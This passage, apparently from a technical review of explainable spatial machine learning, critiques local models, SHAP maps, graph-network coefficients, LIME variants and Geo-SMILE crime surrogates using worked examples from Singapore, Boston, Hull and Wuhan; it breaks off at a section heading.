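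Beyond a certain bandwidth, the correlation between feature importance and the true coefficient $\beta_3$ became negative, so an analyst would report the strongest effects where they are weakest. This is expected when averaging over waves, because a window one and a half wavelengths wide, centred on a crest, includes two troughs and only one full crest.

Liu also compared 28 types of local model and found that good predictions did not guarantee good coefficients. Histogram gradient boosting and an elastic net, a form of linear regression, predicted about equally well, with R² values of 0.456 and 0.454, but their coefficients had average correlations of 0.072 and 0.427 with the true ones. The difference may come from the bandwidths that gave each model its best predictions, which were 660 of the 900 points for the boosting model and 90 for the elastic net. Because each local boosting model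 was fitted to most of the data, together they were close to being one global model.

Liu's way of applying the weights may also cause problems. The framework multiplies both the features and the outcome by $\sqrt{w}$ before training. In a linear regression, this is the same as weighting the errors, but in a tree it changes the relationship between the features and the outcome. Suppose $y = x^2$ everywhere. A distant point with $x = 4$, $y = 16$ and a weight of 0.25 becomes $x = 2$, $y = 8$, while a nearby point with $x = 2$, $y = 4$ and a weight of 1 stays the same. The tree then has to fit two different outcomes for the same $x$. Equal weights inside the window avoid this problem, and they performed better on the curved outcome, with an R² of 0.75 against 0.66 for weights that fade with distance.

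Newer software automates more of these choices. *PyGALAX* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package that grew out of GALAX, a 2025 framework separate from Liu's. At each location, the package selects and tunes an algorithm, such as a random forest or XGBoost, and explains the result with SHAP. It can choose the bandwidth by predictive performance or from the distances over which values cluster, but those distances may not match the distance over which a relationship changes.

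Letting the algorithm vary by location can also create false boundaries in the SHAP maps. Random forests and XGBoost divide credit between correlated features differently, so if the software uses a random forest on one side of a street and XGBoost on the other, the attributions can change at the street even if the housing market does not. A map of the selected algorithms beside the SHAP maps would help readers spot this.

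### Two measures of heat in Singapore

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress*, fitted local XGBoost models to two measures of heat on late mornings in May across 328 subzones of Singapore. The first is land surface temperature, which a satellite measured from roofs, roads and treetops. The second is the Universal Thermal Climate Index (UTCI), which combines air temperature, humidity, wind and radiation into a measure of heat stress on a person. The 26 predictors include building height, tree canopy, greenness and distance to the sea. Each local model used a subzone and its 94 nearest neighbours. The researchers passed the distance weights directly to XGBoost, which avoids the distortion in Liu's method.

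Surface temperature and heat stress (UTCI) followed different patterns. Built-up and paved areas had the hottest surfaces but relatively low heat stress, especially among buildings, which shade pedestrians. Water had the coolest surface but a much higher UTCI, because it has no shade above it and the air is humid. The subzones with the largest mismatches mostly had fairly cool surfaces but high heat stress. A city that planted trees only where surfaces are hot would miss these places.

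The main drivers, ranked by local SHAP values, also differed between surface temperature and UTCI. For surface temperature, they were satellite indices of wetness, greenness and built-up land, along with building density. For UTCI, the top contributor in most subzones was the sky view factor, the share of the sky visible from the ground. Its contribution was positive in the city centre, at the airport and around the western ports, and negative in the forested central catchment. Across all subzones, the contribution changed from negative to positive at a sky view factor of about 0.51. More reflective surfaces were associated with higher heat stress, mostly in open areas, where the authors suggest that pale paving reflects sunlight onto pedestrians.

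The drivers differ partly because of how the two measures were produced. The UTCI values come from a simulation that calculates radiation and shade from the heights of buildings and trees. Its weather inputs have a resolution of about two kilometres, so most of the finer variation has to come from those heights. The sky view factor was calculated from the same heights, so SHAP has largely recovered a rule inside the simulation. Similarly, the wetness, greenness and built-up indices come from other sensor bands of the satellite that measured surface temperature. The mismatch between the two heat maps does not depend on SHAP, and it has some outside support. A separate model of Singapore, calibrated with sensors on a university campus, gave a UTCI map with a correlation of 0.84 across subzones.

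The map of sky view contributions does not show that the effect of openness differs between places, because a single curve for the whole island could produce the same map, as with the house sizes in the first section.

Nor do the accuracy figures show that Singapore needed local models:

| Model | Surface temperature, R² | UTCI, R² |
|---|---|---|
| One XGBoost model, cross-validation | 0.859 | 0.898 |
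| One XGBoost model, separate test set | 0.872 | 0.831 |
| Local XGBoost models, "pseudo-out-of-bag" | 0.855 | 0.905 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the rise for UTCI from 0.831 with the single model to 0.905 with the local models. The 0.831 may be largely due to an unlucky test set, because the single model averaged 0.898 in cross-validation, with a standard deviation of 0.049 across folds. For surface temperature, the local models did slightly worse than the single model.

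The local scores also come from an easier test. Each of the 500 trees in a local model trains on a random 80 percent of the subzones, and the authors count the remaining 20 percent as unseen. But boosted trees build on one another, so a subzone left out of one tree has already influenced most of the trees before it, and no prediction is independent of it. The method would work in a random forest, where the trees are independent and one can average only those that left a subzone out. A fair comparison would drop each subzone completely before fitting its local model, as the authors did when choosing the bandwidth.

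### Reading coefficients from a graph network

Zhu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Uncovering spatial process heterogeneity from graph-based deep spatial regression*, trained a single graph neural network on house prices in Greater Boston and reconstructed spatially varying coefficients from its learned weights. They argue that the true form of a complex spatial process is unknown, so a regression that assumes linear, additive effects will give misleading coefficients.

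The idea builds on a geographically weighted network that Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Spatial regression graph convolutional neural networks*, published in 2022. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RegionGCN*, describe how such a network works. Every place $i$ has its own multiplier $g_{ik}$ for each feature $k$, and the network learns the multipliers along with its other weights. With one layer and no curves, the prediction would be

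$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k a_k\, g_{ik}\, x_{ik} + \frac{1}{d_i} \sum_{j \sim i} \sum_k c_k\, g_{jk}\, x_{jk}$$

The first sum uses the place's own features, and the second averages over its $d_i$ neighbours. The weights $a_k$ and $c_k$ are the same everywhere. In this simple case, $a_k g_{ik}$ is the local slope of feature $k$, like a GWR coefficient. A real network has several layers with a nonlinear function after each, so the slope depends on the other features and the later layers as well as on the multiplier.

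One observed price also cannot determine several multipliers. Suppose a house scores 2 for size and 1 for quality, and its price is 10. If we ignore its neighbours, multipliers of 4 and 2 fit the price exactly, but so do 3 and 4, or 5 and 0. The links between neighbours and the penalties used in training must determine which pair is used.

Guo, Zhu, Fotheringham and colleagues suspect that such networks have too many local weights. They predicted the 2016 presidential vote in 3,108 US counties from 14 features. A network with local multipliers needs 43,512 of them in the first layer alone, but only 60 percent of the counties were available for training. Over ten random splits, this network had an average test R² of 0.890, slightly below the 0.895 of the same network without local multipliers. GWR scored 0.872. Giving each region, instead of each county, its own weights raised the network's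 average to 0.904.

Guo and colleagues' algorithm learns the regions by moving counties across regional borders whenever this reduces the training error. The resulting maps varied considerably between runs. The average agreement between the ten maps and the combined map was 0.458, on a scale where 1 means identical regions. Guo and colleagues call the regions exploratory.

Zhu and colleagues report a better fit for Boston than spatial regression baselines, but those baselines are a modest standard for house prices. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Geerts and colleagues in which graph networks generally failed to beat well-tuned tree models on six housing data sets.

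The case for the coefficients themselves rests on a diagnostic test. In an earlier conference abstract, Zhu, in *XSRGCNN*, describes it as examining the "power of determinants" of the local coefficients on the target variable. That term usually refers to the q statistic, which sorts places into groups and measures how much of the outcome's variance lies between the groups:

$$q = 1 - \frac{\sum_h n_h\, \sigma_h^2}{n\, \sigma^2}$$

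Here $n_h$ and $\sigma_h^2$ are the number of places and the variance of the outcome in group $h$, and $n$ and $\sigma^2$ are the same quantities for all places. Grouping by the coefficients gives a high $q$ if places with similar coefficients have similar prices. The Boston coefficients consistently had more explanatory power than those from GWR, and GeoDI Lab's *New Paper on Deep Explainable Spatial Regression* (2026), the research group's own summary, suggests that they represent the underlying process more faithfully.

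This kind of test does not support that conclusion, because wrong coefficients can score higher on it than correct ones. Suppose two 100-square-metre houses in a cheap district sell for $300,000 each, and two of the same size in an expensive district sell for $500,000 each. Buyers pay $2,000 per square metre everywhere, plus $100,000 for an address in the cheap district or $300,000 for one in the expensive district. The true slope is the same for all four houses, so they fall into one group and $q$ is 0. A model that wrongly attributes the whole price to size would give slopes of $3,000 and $5,000 per square metre. Grouping the houses by those slopes separates the districts perfectly, so $q$ is 1. A simulation with known slopes, like Liu's, would be a better test of whether the network improves on GWR.

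### Rewarding explanations that agree

*SX-GeoTree* builds a preference about explanations into training. For every possible split, the algorithm calculates SHAP values and links observations that have similar ones. It also links observations with similar features or, in a second version, similar GWR coefficients, and multiplies the two sets of links. A score called modularity is high if the combined network falls into clear groups. The algorithm then chooses the split with the largest gain:

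$$\text{gain} = (1 - |I|) \times \text{modularity} \times \text{reduction in squared error}$$

where $I$ is Moran's I for the prediction errors. Physical neighbours have no special status in the modularity term, although their GWR coefficients do tend to be similar.

This rule can favour a split that predicts less well. Suppose two splits leave the same Moran's I, but one reduces the error by 10 with a modularity of 0.10 and the other reduces it by 6 with a modularity of 0.20. The rule selects the second, which scores 1.2 against 1.0. The doubling of modularity mentioned in the section on Chicago is therefore what the algorithm was built to produce. It came from the version that compares features, which had a test R² of 0.75 in Seattle, against 0.78 for an ordinary decision tree. The GWR version came closer, at 0.77, but its modularity rose less, from 0.04 to 0.08.

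If the agreement between explanations reflected a real pattern, rewarding it might improve predictions. The study has four comparisons of trees with and without the modularity term, two in Seattle and two in Fujian. Test R² was identical in three of them. In the fourth it rose from 0.74 to 0.77, but with only 83 counties in Fujian, that could easily be chance. The reward seems to favor trees with more consistent explanations over others that are about equally accurate. That consistency may help a planner who needs to give similar reasons for similar cases, but it also makes it easier to miss a real break between similar places, such as the edge of a school district.

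Local models produce some smoothness even when training doesn't reward it, because neighbouring models share most of their training data. Two adjacent subzones in Singapore will usually share many of their 94 neighbours, so their SHAP values should be similar even if the data are mostly noise.

### Small windows and correlated features

Built-in coefficients need no separate approximation, but whether they describe the city depends on the data used to fit them, and a local model has much less data than a global one. If Singapore's subzones were spread evenly, the bisquare weights would make 94 neighbours equivalent to about 52 equally weighted ones, or two for each predictor. XGBoost can still predict well from so little data, but small changes in the sample may alter which of several related features it uses.

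Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf (2005), in *Multicollinearity and correlation among local regression coefficients in geographically weighted regression*, raised a related objection to GWR. They found that local coefficients can be collinear, meaning that one map closely follows or mirrors another, even if the underlying variables are uncorrelated. Their experiments used spatial eigenvectors as variables. Two such patterns might be waves a quarter of a wavelength apart, which are uncorrelated over the whole map. Inside a narrow window, however, each wave is nearly a straight line, so one almost determines the other. Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf advise caution in interpreting maps of GWR coefficients.

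For two standardised features with correlation $r$ inside a window of $n$ equally weighted observations, the standard error of each slope is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,(1 - r^2)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the random error. The errors of the two slopes have a correlation of $-r$. With $r = 0.9$, a window that overstates the effect of floor area will therefore usually understate the effect of the number of rooms. The two maps will look like opposites, and a reader could easily invent a reason why buyers in some districts care about space and in others about rooms.

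Fotheringham and Oshan (2016), in *Geographically weighted regression and multicollinearity: dispelling the myth*, dispute the claim that GWR is highly susceptible to collinearity. Both sides have a point, because the effect of collinearity depends on the size of the window. With $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.9$, the formula gives a standard error of 0.32 in a window of 50 observations but only 0.10 in a window of 500. That is lower than the 0.14 that 50 observations give with no correlation at all. Collinearity is mainly a danger in small windows, where features are also most likely to be correlated by chance.

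The Singapore study checked correlations between its predictors across the whole city and found most of them below 0.8. As the wave example shows, citywide correlations are a poor guide to correlations within windows of 94 neighbours. Trees have no slopes to inflate, but they can switch credit from one correlated feature to another between adjacent windows, which has a similar effect on the map. Calculating the correlations inside each window would show where to distrust the map.

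### Contributions measured from different baselines

Even perfectly estimated local models can produce SHAP maps that are hard to compare across a city. TreeSHAP takes its averages from the data used to train the trees, so by default each local model measures contributions from the average of its own neighbourhood. Here are three invented subzones with the same sky view factor, in a city where the average is 0.55:

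| Subzone | Sky view factor | Local average | Effect of +0.1 on UTCI | Contribution, local baseline | Contribution, city baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2 °C | +0.2 °C | +0.1 °C |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.2 °C | −0.2 °C | +0.1 °C |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.4 °C | +0.2 °C | +0.2 °C |

A and B are equally open, and openness has the same effect in both, but their local contributions have opposite signs. A and C have the same local contribution, although the effect in C is twice as strong. These mismatches arise because the local values don't share a zero point. Each value is correct as a comparison with the subzone's surroundings, which is the comparison Zhao and colleagues wanted in Beijing.

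Rankings of features have the same problem. If the subzones used to fit a forest all have nearly the same sky view factor, that feature's contributions will be small there, however strongly shade affects heat stress. A map of the most important feature in each place therefore partly shows which features vary nearby.

Using the same background data for every local model would restore a common baseline, but it would require predictions far outside each model's training data. A model trained on forest has no data from open squares, so its decision trees would repeat the prediction for the most open forest in its training data. A safer, more limited comparison would raise the sky view factor from 0.5 to 0.6 in each local model, hold the other features at the same values, and map the change in predicted UTCI only where the local data include such conditions.

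## Surrogate models of crime in Hull

A local surrogate learns from another model's predictions, whereas the local models in Singapore learned from data about the city. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local surrogate method, which explains one prediction at a time.

Suppose a model predicts 31 crimes next month in one part of a city, based on past crime and the number of bars. The analyst first makes altered copies of the area's record, in which some features keep their values and others take a typical value. The model then makes a prediction for each copy. Next, each copy gets a weight that depends on its distance $D$ from the original record. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight fades. If $D$ is the number of replaced features and $\sigma = 1$, the four possible copies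 look like this:

| Features kept | Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 31 | 1 |
| Past crime | 22 | 0.37 |
| Bars | 13 | 0.37 |
| None | 10 | 0.02 |

Finally, the analyst fits a linear regression to the predictions by weighted least squares, as GWR does with house sales, and reads the coefficients as the explanation. Here they are 17.6 for past crime and 8.6 for bars, close to the drops in the prediction when only that feature is replaced, which are 18 and 9. With equal weights, the coefficients would be 15 and 6, which in this example are the Shapley values. So $\sigma$ matters as much as the bandwidth does in GWR, because the coefficients of a local fit measure something different from those of a broad one.

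With many features, LIME tries only a random sample of altered copies of the observation, and a different sample can give a different explanation. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) lists this instability among LIME's weaknesses, along with low local fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is strongly curved even close to the observation. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fidelity on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

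### States as neighbourhoods

Closeness in LIME has nothing to do with the map. Two households with similar ages and incomes are close even if one lives in Maine and the other in Texas. Jin, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting households’ residential mobility trajectories with geographically localized interpretable model-agnostic explanation (GLIME)*, replaced this with geographic closeness. (Their method is unrelated to the one by Tan and colleagues, despite the name.) In simplified notation, with $f$ for the complex model and $g$ for the simple one, the two methods minimise

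$$\text{LIME: } \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 \qquad\quad \text{GLIME: } \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{region}} \bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The weights $\pi_x(z)$ disappear, so every household in the region counts equally. Jin and colleagues used US states as regions. Their data covered 1,126,678 households from 2012 to 2019. For each year, a neural network for sequences predicted whether a household would stay, move within its county, move to another county or move to another state.

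To explain the network, they perturbed five groups of inputs and compared how much each group mattered in each state. They report no coefficients from a linear model, so in practice this was more a sensitivity test for each state than a surrogate. A household's history of moves mattered most in every state, followed by neighbourhood characteristics and the state itself. Neighbourhood and state factors were unusually important in North Carolina and Delaware, as were individual and housing factors in Utah, North Dakota and Washington.

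The network was 82.1 percent accurate, but households stayed put in 78.8 percent of the yearly records, so always predicting "no move" would have been nearly as accurate. It recognised only 11 percent of moves within a county and 19 percent of moves between states. Its balanced accuracy, the average success rate over the four outcomes, was 0.387, compared with 0.25 for always predicting "no move". More than 95 percent of its correct predictions were for households that stayed, so the importance scores may reflect who stays more than why people move.

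Li considers GLIME useful when the study is interested in fixed regions themselves, such as administrative areas. Otherwise, the borders can mislead. For example, Jin and colleagues point out that the New York metropolitan area spans three states, so a short move within it can count as interstate.

### Moving parts of Hull on paper

Geo-SMILE, which Mohammadi and Aslansefat presented in November 2026, treats a change of location as a perturbation. Their main case is Hull, a port city in northern England with 168 small census areas. An XGBoost model predicts the number of crimes in each area next month from the area's coordinates and 30 other predictors, including past crime, the season, census data and the road network. It trained on data up to June 2025. For months from January 2026 onwards, its R² was 0.895 and its average error was 4.83 crimes per area.

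The method has two separate branches. The Feature branch leaves every area where it is and replaces a random subset of the 30 predictors, half of them on average, with their medians. The Geo branch picks between five and ten areas and gives each the coordinates of another randomly chosen area. A relocated area keeps its residents, roads and past crime. Each branch repeats this 4,000 times. Each time, the software makes ten versions of the altered data and averages the model's predictions across them. The versions differ by small random changes and, in the Geo branch, by where the areas are moved.

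The weights come from SMILE, a variant of LIME that Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, designed to make explanations more stable. It compares whole distributions of values where LIME compares single points. Geo-SMILE measures the difference between the original and altered values of each input by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the area between their two cumulative distribution curves. If 5 percent of the areas move two standard deviations east and nothing else changes, the distance for the east–west coordinate is 0.1. For alteration $j$, the total distance and the weight are

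$$D_j = \sum_c W_1\bigl(\hat F_{0,c},\, \hat F_{j,c}\bigr), \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{D_j}{\sigma}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $\hat F_{0,c}$ and $\hat F_{j,c}$ are the distributions of input $c$ before and after the change, in standardised units. The Feature branch adds up the distances for the predictors, and the Geo branch adds up those for the two coordinates. The width $\sigma$ is the median distance in the training sample, so a change of median distance gets a weight of 0.37.

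Each branch then fits a ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients slightly towards zero. In the Geo branch, the inputs record which areas moved, and the outcome is the average prediction for the whole city. Mohammadi and Aslansefat reverse the sign of each coefficient and call the result GeoSensitivity. A GeoSensitivity of 0.01 means that keeping an area in its true position, rather than moving it somewhere random, raises the average prediction by 0.01 crimes a month. Since the average covers 168 areas, that is about 1.7 crimes a month in the area itself.

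### Two fidelity scores with different meanings

Mohammadi and Aslansefat tested each surrogate on a fifth of the alterations, which they had kept out of the fitting. They also applied the method to Li's Seattle and Chicago data, where the Geo branch moves groups of house sales or census tracts. The weighted R² values show how well the linear surrogates reproduced XGBoost's predictions:

| City | Feature branch | Geo branch |
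|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.910 | 0.906 |
| Seattle | 0.989 | 0.842 |
| Chicago | 0.940 | 0.844 |

The Geo scores are weaker evidence than they appear. XGBoost scores each area separately, so moving one area changes only that area's own prediction. Let $s_g$ be 1 if area $g$ moves and 0 if it stays, and let $\Delta_g$ be the average change in its predicted crime when it moves. The expected citywide average is then

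$$\bar y = \frac{1}{168}\left(\sum_g \hat y_g + \sum_g s_g\,\Delta_g\right)$$

This is a linear function of the $s_g$ however complicated the model is, so a linear surrogate is bound to fit well. Most of its error comes from the random choice of destinations. Apart from the slight shrinkage, GeoSensitivity is $-\Delta_g/168$. An analyst could calculate it without a surrogate by placing every area at each of the other 167 positions. For one month of data, that takes 28,056 predictions, compared with 6.7 million for the sampling procedure.

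The Feature branch is a more demanding test because predictors can interact inside the trees. When Mohammadi and Aslansefat tried ten types of model on the Hull data, two of the neural networks failed this test because a linear surrogate could not capture how they responded to missing features.

But the Feature surrogate is hardly local, because replacing each of the 30 predictors with probability one half leaves almost no records close to the original. Out of 4,000 altered records, on average less than one has five or fewer predictors replaced, while about 80 percent have between 12 and 18 replaced. The coefficients therefore describe how the model behaves with around half of its information missing. In the bars example, this would be like reading the coefficients from the bottom three rows of the table.

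Geo-SMILE's Wasserstein weights make little difference to fidelity. In Hull's Feature branch, ridge regression had a fidelity of 0.9098 with the weights and 0.9096 without them. In the Geo branch, the unweighted version was slightly better, at 0.9074 against 0.9055. The largest gain from weighting in any of the three cities was 0.007. The weights are the main thing that Geo-SMILE takes from SMILE, and these results give little reason to prefer them to equal weights.

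### Predictors that cancel out

Averaging over the whole city causes a separate problem for the ranking of predictors. Suppose a predictor has the same slope $b$ everywhere. Replacing it with its median raises the prediction in some areas and lowers it in others, so the citywide coefficient is only

$$b\,(\bar x - \text{median of } x)$$

If five areas have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean equals the median, so the coefficient is zero however strong the effect. Changing the last value to 40 raises the mean to 10 but leaves the median at 3, so the coefficient becomes $7b$. Predictors with skewed distributions, such as crime counts in a city with a few very busy areas, therefore tend to rank higher.

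The Seattle results suggest that this cancellation matters in practice. The four highest-ranked predictors were construction grade, age, condition and lot size. Living area was not among them, although it had a far wider range of effects than age, condition or lot size in Li's analysis of the same sales. Mohammadi and Aslansefat also fit surrogates to the predictions for individual places, which avoids the cancellation. They use these local surrogates to map single predictors.

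Many of the altered records could not exist. The Hull model has five measures of past crime: the counts from one, two and three months earlier, and averages over three and six months. For an area with 40 crimes every month, an alteration might lower the latest count to 10 but leave the other counts and the three-month average at 40. Fifteen out of 16 alterations keep some of the five measures and replace others. The surrogate's coefficients therefore depend on XGBoost's predictions for contradictory records, which never occurred in its training data.

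### A map of location from a model that hardly needs it

Including coordinates did not improve the accuracy of the Hull model, which had an R² of 0.8952 with them and 0.8957 without. The GeoSensitivity map still shows a detailed pattern, with the largest values in some central and riverside areas.

A model can use coordinates without needing them. Each area has a fixed position and, in these data, an essentially fixed census profile and road network. Either the position or the other features are enough to tell the areas apart, so XGBoost can split on a coordinate or on the share of renters and sort the records in much the same way. The version without coordinates would have a GeoSensitivity of zero everywhere, since moving an area would not change its inputs. Two models with the same accuracy would thus produce different maps, one detailed and one blank, and there is no reason in the crime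 data to believe the detailed one.

The relocations also create combinations of place and features that never appeared in training, like the waterfront house away from the water, and here they affect every coefficient on the map. High fidelity does not rule out this problem, because the held-out alterations contain the same kind of impossible places as the ones used for fitting. Mohammadi and Aslansefat recommend that future work reduce such combinations by restricting where areas can move.

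The colours may partly show how much crime each area has. The Hull model is a Poisson model, which predicts counts by multiplying effects together. If moving an area lowers its prediction by 5 percent, an area with 60 predicted crimes loses three and an area with six loses 0.3. The first would look ten times as sensitive to location, although the proportional effect is the same. Dividing each area's $\Delta_g$ by its predicted count would remove this difference.

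### An extra neighbour and one expert

To test stability, Mohammadi and Aslansefat added one real neighbouring area to the Hull data, first to the north and then in each of the other directions, and recalculated the explanations. The rankings by signed GeoSensitivity before and after each addition correlated at about 0.94. At least 19 of the 20 areas with the largest absolute values stayed in the top 20, and no added area entered it. In the Feature branch, the correlation was 0.974 and the top three predictors did not change.

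This test is relatively easy to pass because the fitted model stayed the same. An extra area could affect the others only by becoming one more possible destination and by slightly changing the average. The exact coefficients should therefore barely change, and much of the gap between 0.94 and a perfect correlation is probably sampling noise, especially among areas with values near zero. The Seattle and Chicago tests were stricter because they withheld a cluster of places, retrained XGBoost and then added the cluster back. The signed rankings still had average correlations of 0.992 and 0.978.

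Hull is the only case with an outside reference, which came from a domain expert. Before the comparison, the expert chose the ten predictors most relevant to next month's crime and marked the parts of the city that seemed most informative about crime patterns. These zones covered 58 of the 168 areas. An area counted as covered if at least a fifth of its land, or at least 0.1 square kilometres, lay inside them.

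| | Predictors | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by Geo-SMILE | 10 of 30 | 20 of 168 |
| Also chosen by the expert | 7 | 16 |
| Matches expected by chance | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.60 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen item on the expert's list ranks above a randomly chosen item that is not on it, so chance gives 0.5. For areas, Geo-SMILE scores only 0.60 despite 16 matches in its top 20, because below the top 20 its ranking agrees with the expert no better than chance. There are 58 × 110 = 6,380 pairs of a marked and an unmarked area, and Geo-SMILE orders about 3,845 of them correctly. The 16 matches account for at least 1,696 of these, because each one outranks all 106 unmarked areas below the top 20. That leaves at most 2,149 correct pairs out of 4,452 among the remaining 148 areas, or 48 percent.

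The match in the top 20 is still striking. Mohammadi and Aslansefat calculate a probability of about one in 80,000 that it arose by chance, but their calculation treats the areas as interchangeable. The expert marked zones that can cover several neighbouring areas, and a tree model tends to respond similarly to neighbouring positions, so chance overlap between a few clusters could produce many matches. A fairer test would move the expert's zones around the map at random, keeping their shapes, and count how often they cover 16 of the top 20 areas.

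Chance is also a weak baseline. An expert on crime in Hull will probably mark places with a lot of crime, and GeoSensitivity probably tends to be larger there for the reason given above. Ranking the areas by last month's crime count might match the expert just as well, without any explanation method. The comparison of predictors has the same weakness, since almost any sensible ranking would put past crime near the top. Mohammadi and Aslansefat did not test either result against such a simple ranking. A second expert might also have drawn a different map.

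Agreement with an expert can be the wrong goal for a model explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation was useful because no expert would have named those words.

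### Recorded crime and actual crime

The Hull model predicts police-recorded crime. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, explains in its 2026 user guide that these figures leave out offences that nobody reported or the police did not record, and that changes in police activity can affect them. The statistics regulator removed the figures' official accreditation in 2014 over doubts about their quality. It recognised significant improvements in 2024, but most of the figures remain unaccredited.

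*Humberside Police* (2018), a report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, estimated that the force, which covers Hull, recorded 85.7 percent of the crimes reported to it and missed over 14,200 a year. Across England and Wales, the share recorded rose from 80.5 percent in 2014 to 94.8 percent in 2025, according to HMICFRS's *How effectively do police record crime*. In 2026, though, HMICFRS's *PEEL 2025–27* still listed crime recording among the improvements Humberside needed to make in protecting vulnerable people.

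If the police missed the same share of crimes everywhere, it would do little harm to the explanations, because all the counts would shrink by the same proportion. Uneven recording does more harm. If two areas each have 50 crimes a month and the police record 90 percent in one and 70 percent in the other, the recorded counts are 45 and 35. A model will attribute the difference of ten to the areas' residents, roads or coordinates. Testing the model on later months will not expose the error if the later records have the same gap.

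The published locations also distort a map of small areas. *About data.police.uk*, the documentation for the Hull crime data, explains that the website replaces each crime's position with the nearest point on a fixed list to protect privacy. These points include street centres, supermarkets, nightclubs and hospitals. The website then assigns the crime to the census area that contains the point. Crimes on one side of a boundary can therefore count towards the area on the other side month after month, and a model could learn this as a lasting effect of location. The original positions are also uncertain, and estimates of their accuracy range from 60 to 97 percent between police forces.

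Police forecasts can also influence the records that later models learn from. In 2025, the police inspectorate found that Humberside Police uses past crime data, call logs and other information to forecast demand and identify high-risk places, which can help it decide where to send officers. Some offences, such as drug possession, have no victim to report them and are often discovered only when an officer is present. If a forecast sends more patrols to one area, recorded possession offences there may rise even if drug use does not, and a model trained on the new records will rank the area's past crime as an even stronger predictor.

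## Explaining a graph neural network on Wuhan's streets

XGBoost predicted crime in each part of Hull from that area's own record. This approach suits road traffic less well, because a taxi that leaves one road has to enter another. *Explainable Spatially-Explicit GeoAI in Urban Analytics* (Liu, Zhang and Biljecki, 2024) therefore used a graph neural network for the streets of Wuhan, China. The model's prediction for a road also depends on the roads connected to it, so an explanation has to cover the connections as well as the features.

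Each of 5,075 roads is a node in the graph, and links join roads that meet. An image-recognition network sorted the contents of 56,560 street-view panoramas into 19 kinds of object, such as road, sky, building, car and pedestrian. A road's features are the average share of its panoramas that each kind fills. The graph neural network predicts the volume of taxi traffic on each road on one Saturday, 3 July 2021, in five classes from 0 (least) to 4 (most). In a second task, it predicts one of five population classes for each of 881 neighbourhoods from a graph of that neighbourhood's roads.

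### How a road takes in its neighbours

The model is a graph convolutional network with two layers. Each layer blends a road's numbers with those of its neighbours and then transforms the result:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\bigr)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per road, which starts as the table of features. Multiplying it by $\hat{A}$, a scaled table of links, replaces each row with a weighted average of the rows for that road and its neighbours. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights learned in training, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer replaces ReLU with a function that produces a probability for each class.

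Suppose that roads A, B and C form a chain, and that cars fill 10, 4 and 1 percent of their pictures, respectively. If each layer takes a plain average of a road's value and its neighbors' values, the first layer gives A the value 7, B 5 and C 2.5. The second layer gives A the average of 7 and 5, which is 6. This value depends partly on C's, although A and C don't meet.

The model uses the same weights for every road and has no coordinates, so two roads with the same pictures and surroundings get the same prediction anywhere in Wuhan. In the Boston network, by contrast, each place had its own multipliers. Explanations for the Wuhan model can differ between roads only because the roads' pictures or connections differ. They cannot show that buyers, drivers or residents respond differently in two districts that look the same.

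### A small subgraph that keeps the prediction

To explain the network, Liu and colleagues used GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in *GNNExplainer* (2019). It looks for a small part of the graph, $G_S$, and a set of features, $X_S$, that are enough to preserve the prediction $Y$. Formally, it maximises the mutual information between the two:

$$\max_{G_S,\,X_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

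$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so the task is to find the part of the graph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction.

GNNExplainer multiplies each link and each feature by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and adjusts the masks step by step, because trying every possible subset of links is impractical on a large graph. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the extra terms in the calculation that push the masks towards 0 or 1 and keep the selection small. The final masks are the importance scores.

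Here is a simplified example for an invented road whose links are either kept or dropped. The software minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted class's probability plus a penalty, here 0.05 per link:

| Links kept | Probability of class 4 | Negative log | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

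Keeping four links is best here, but with a penalty of 0.001 per link, keeping all 15 would be better. The number of "important" roads therefore depends partly on the penalty chosen.

*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this objective captures sufficiency, meaning that the selected part is enough for the prediction. That part may not be necessary. Suppose that either buses or trucks alone would lead the network to put a road in class 4. GNNExplainer can keep the buses and drop the trucks, but removing the buses from the original record would not change the prediction, because the trucks would still be there. Liu and colleagues instead describe the method as removing nodes or links and treating them as essential if the prediction changes. Anyone who reads the scores that way would wrongly conclude that removing the buses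 would take this road out of class 4.

### Jiefang Avenue

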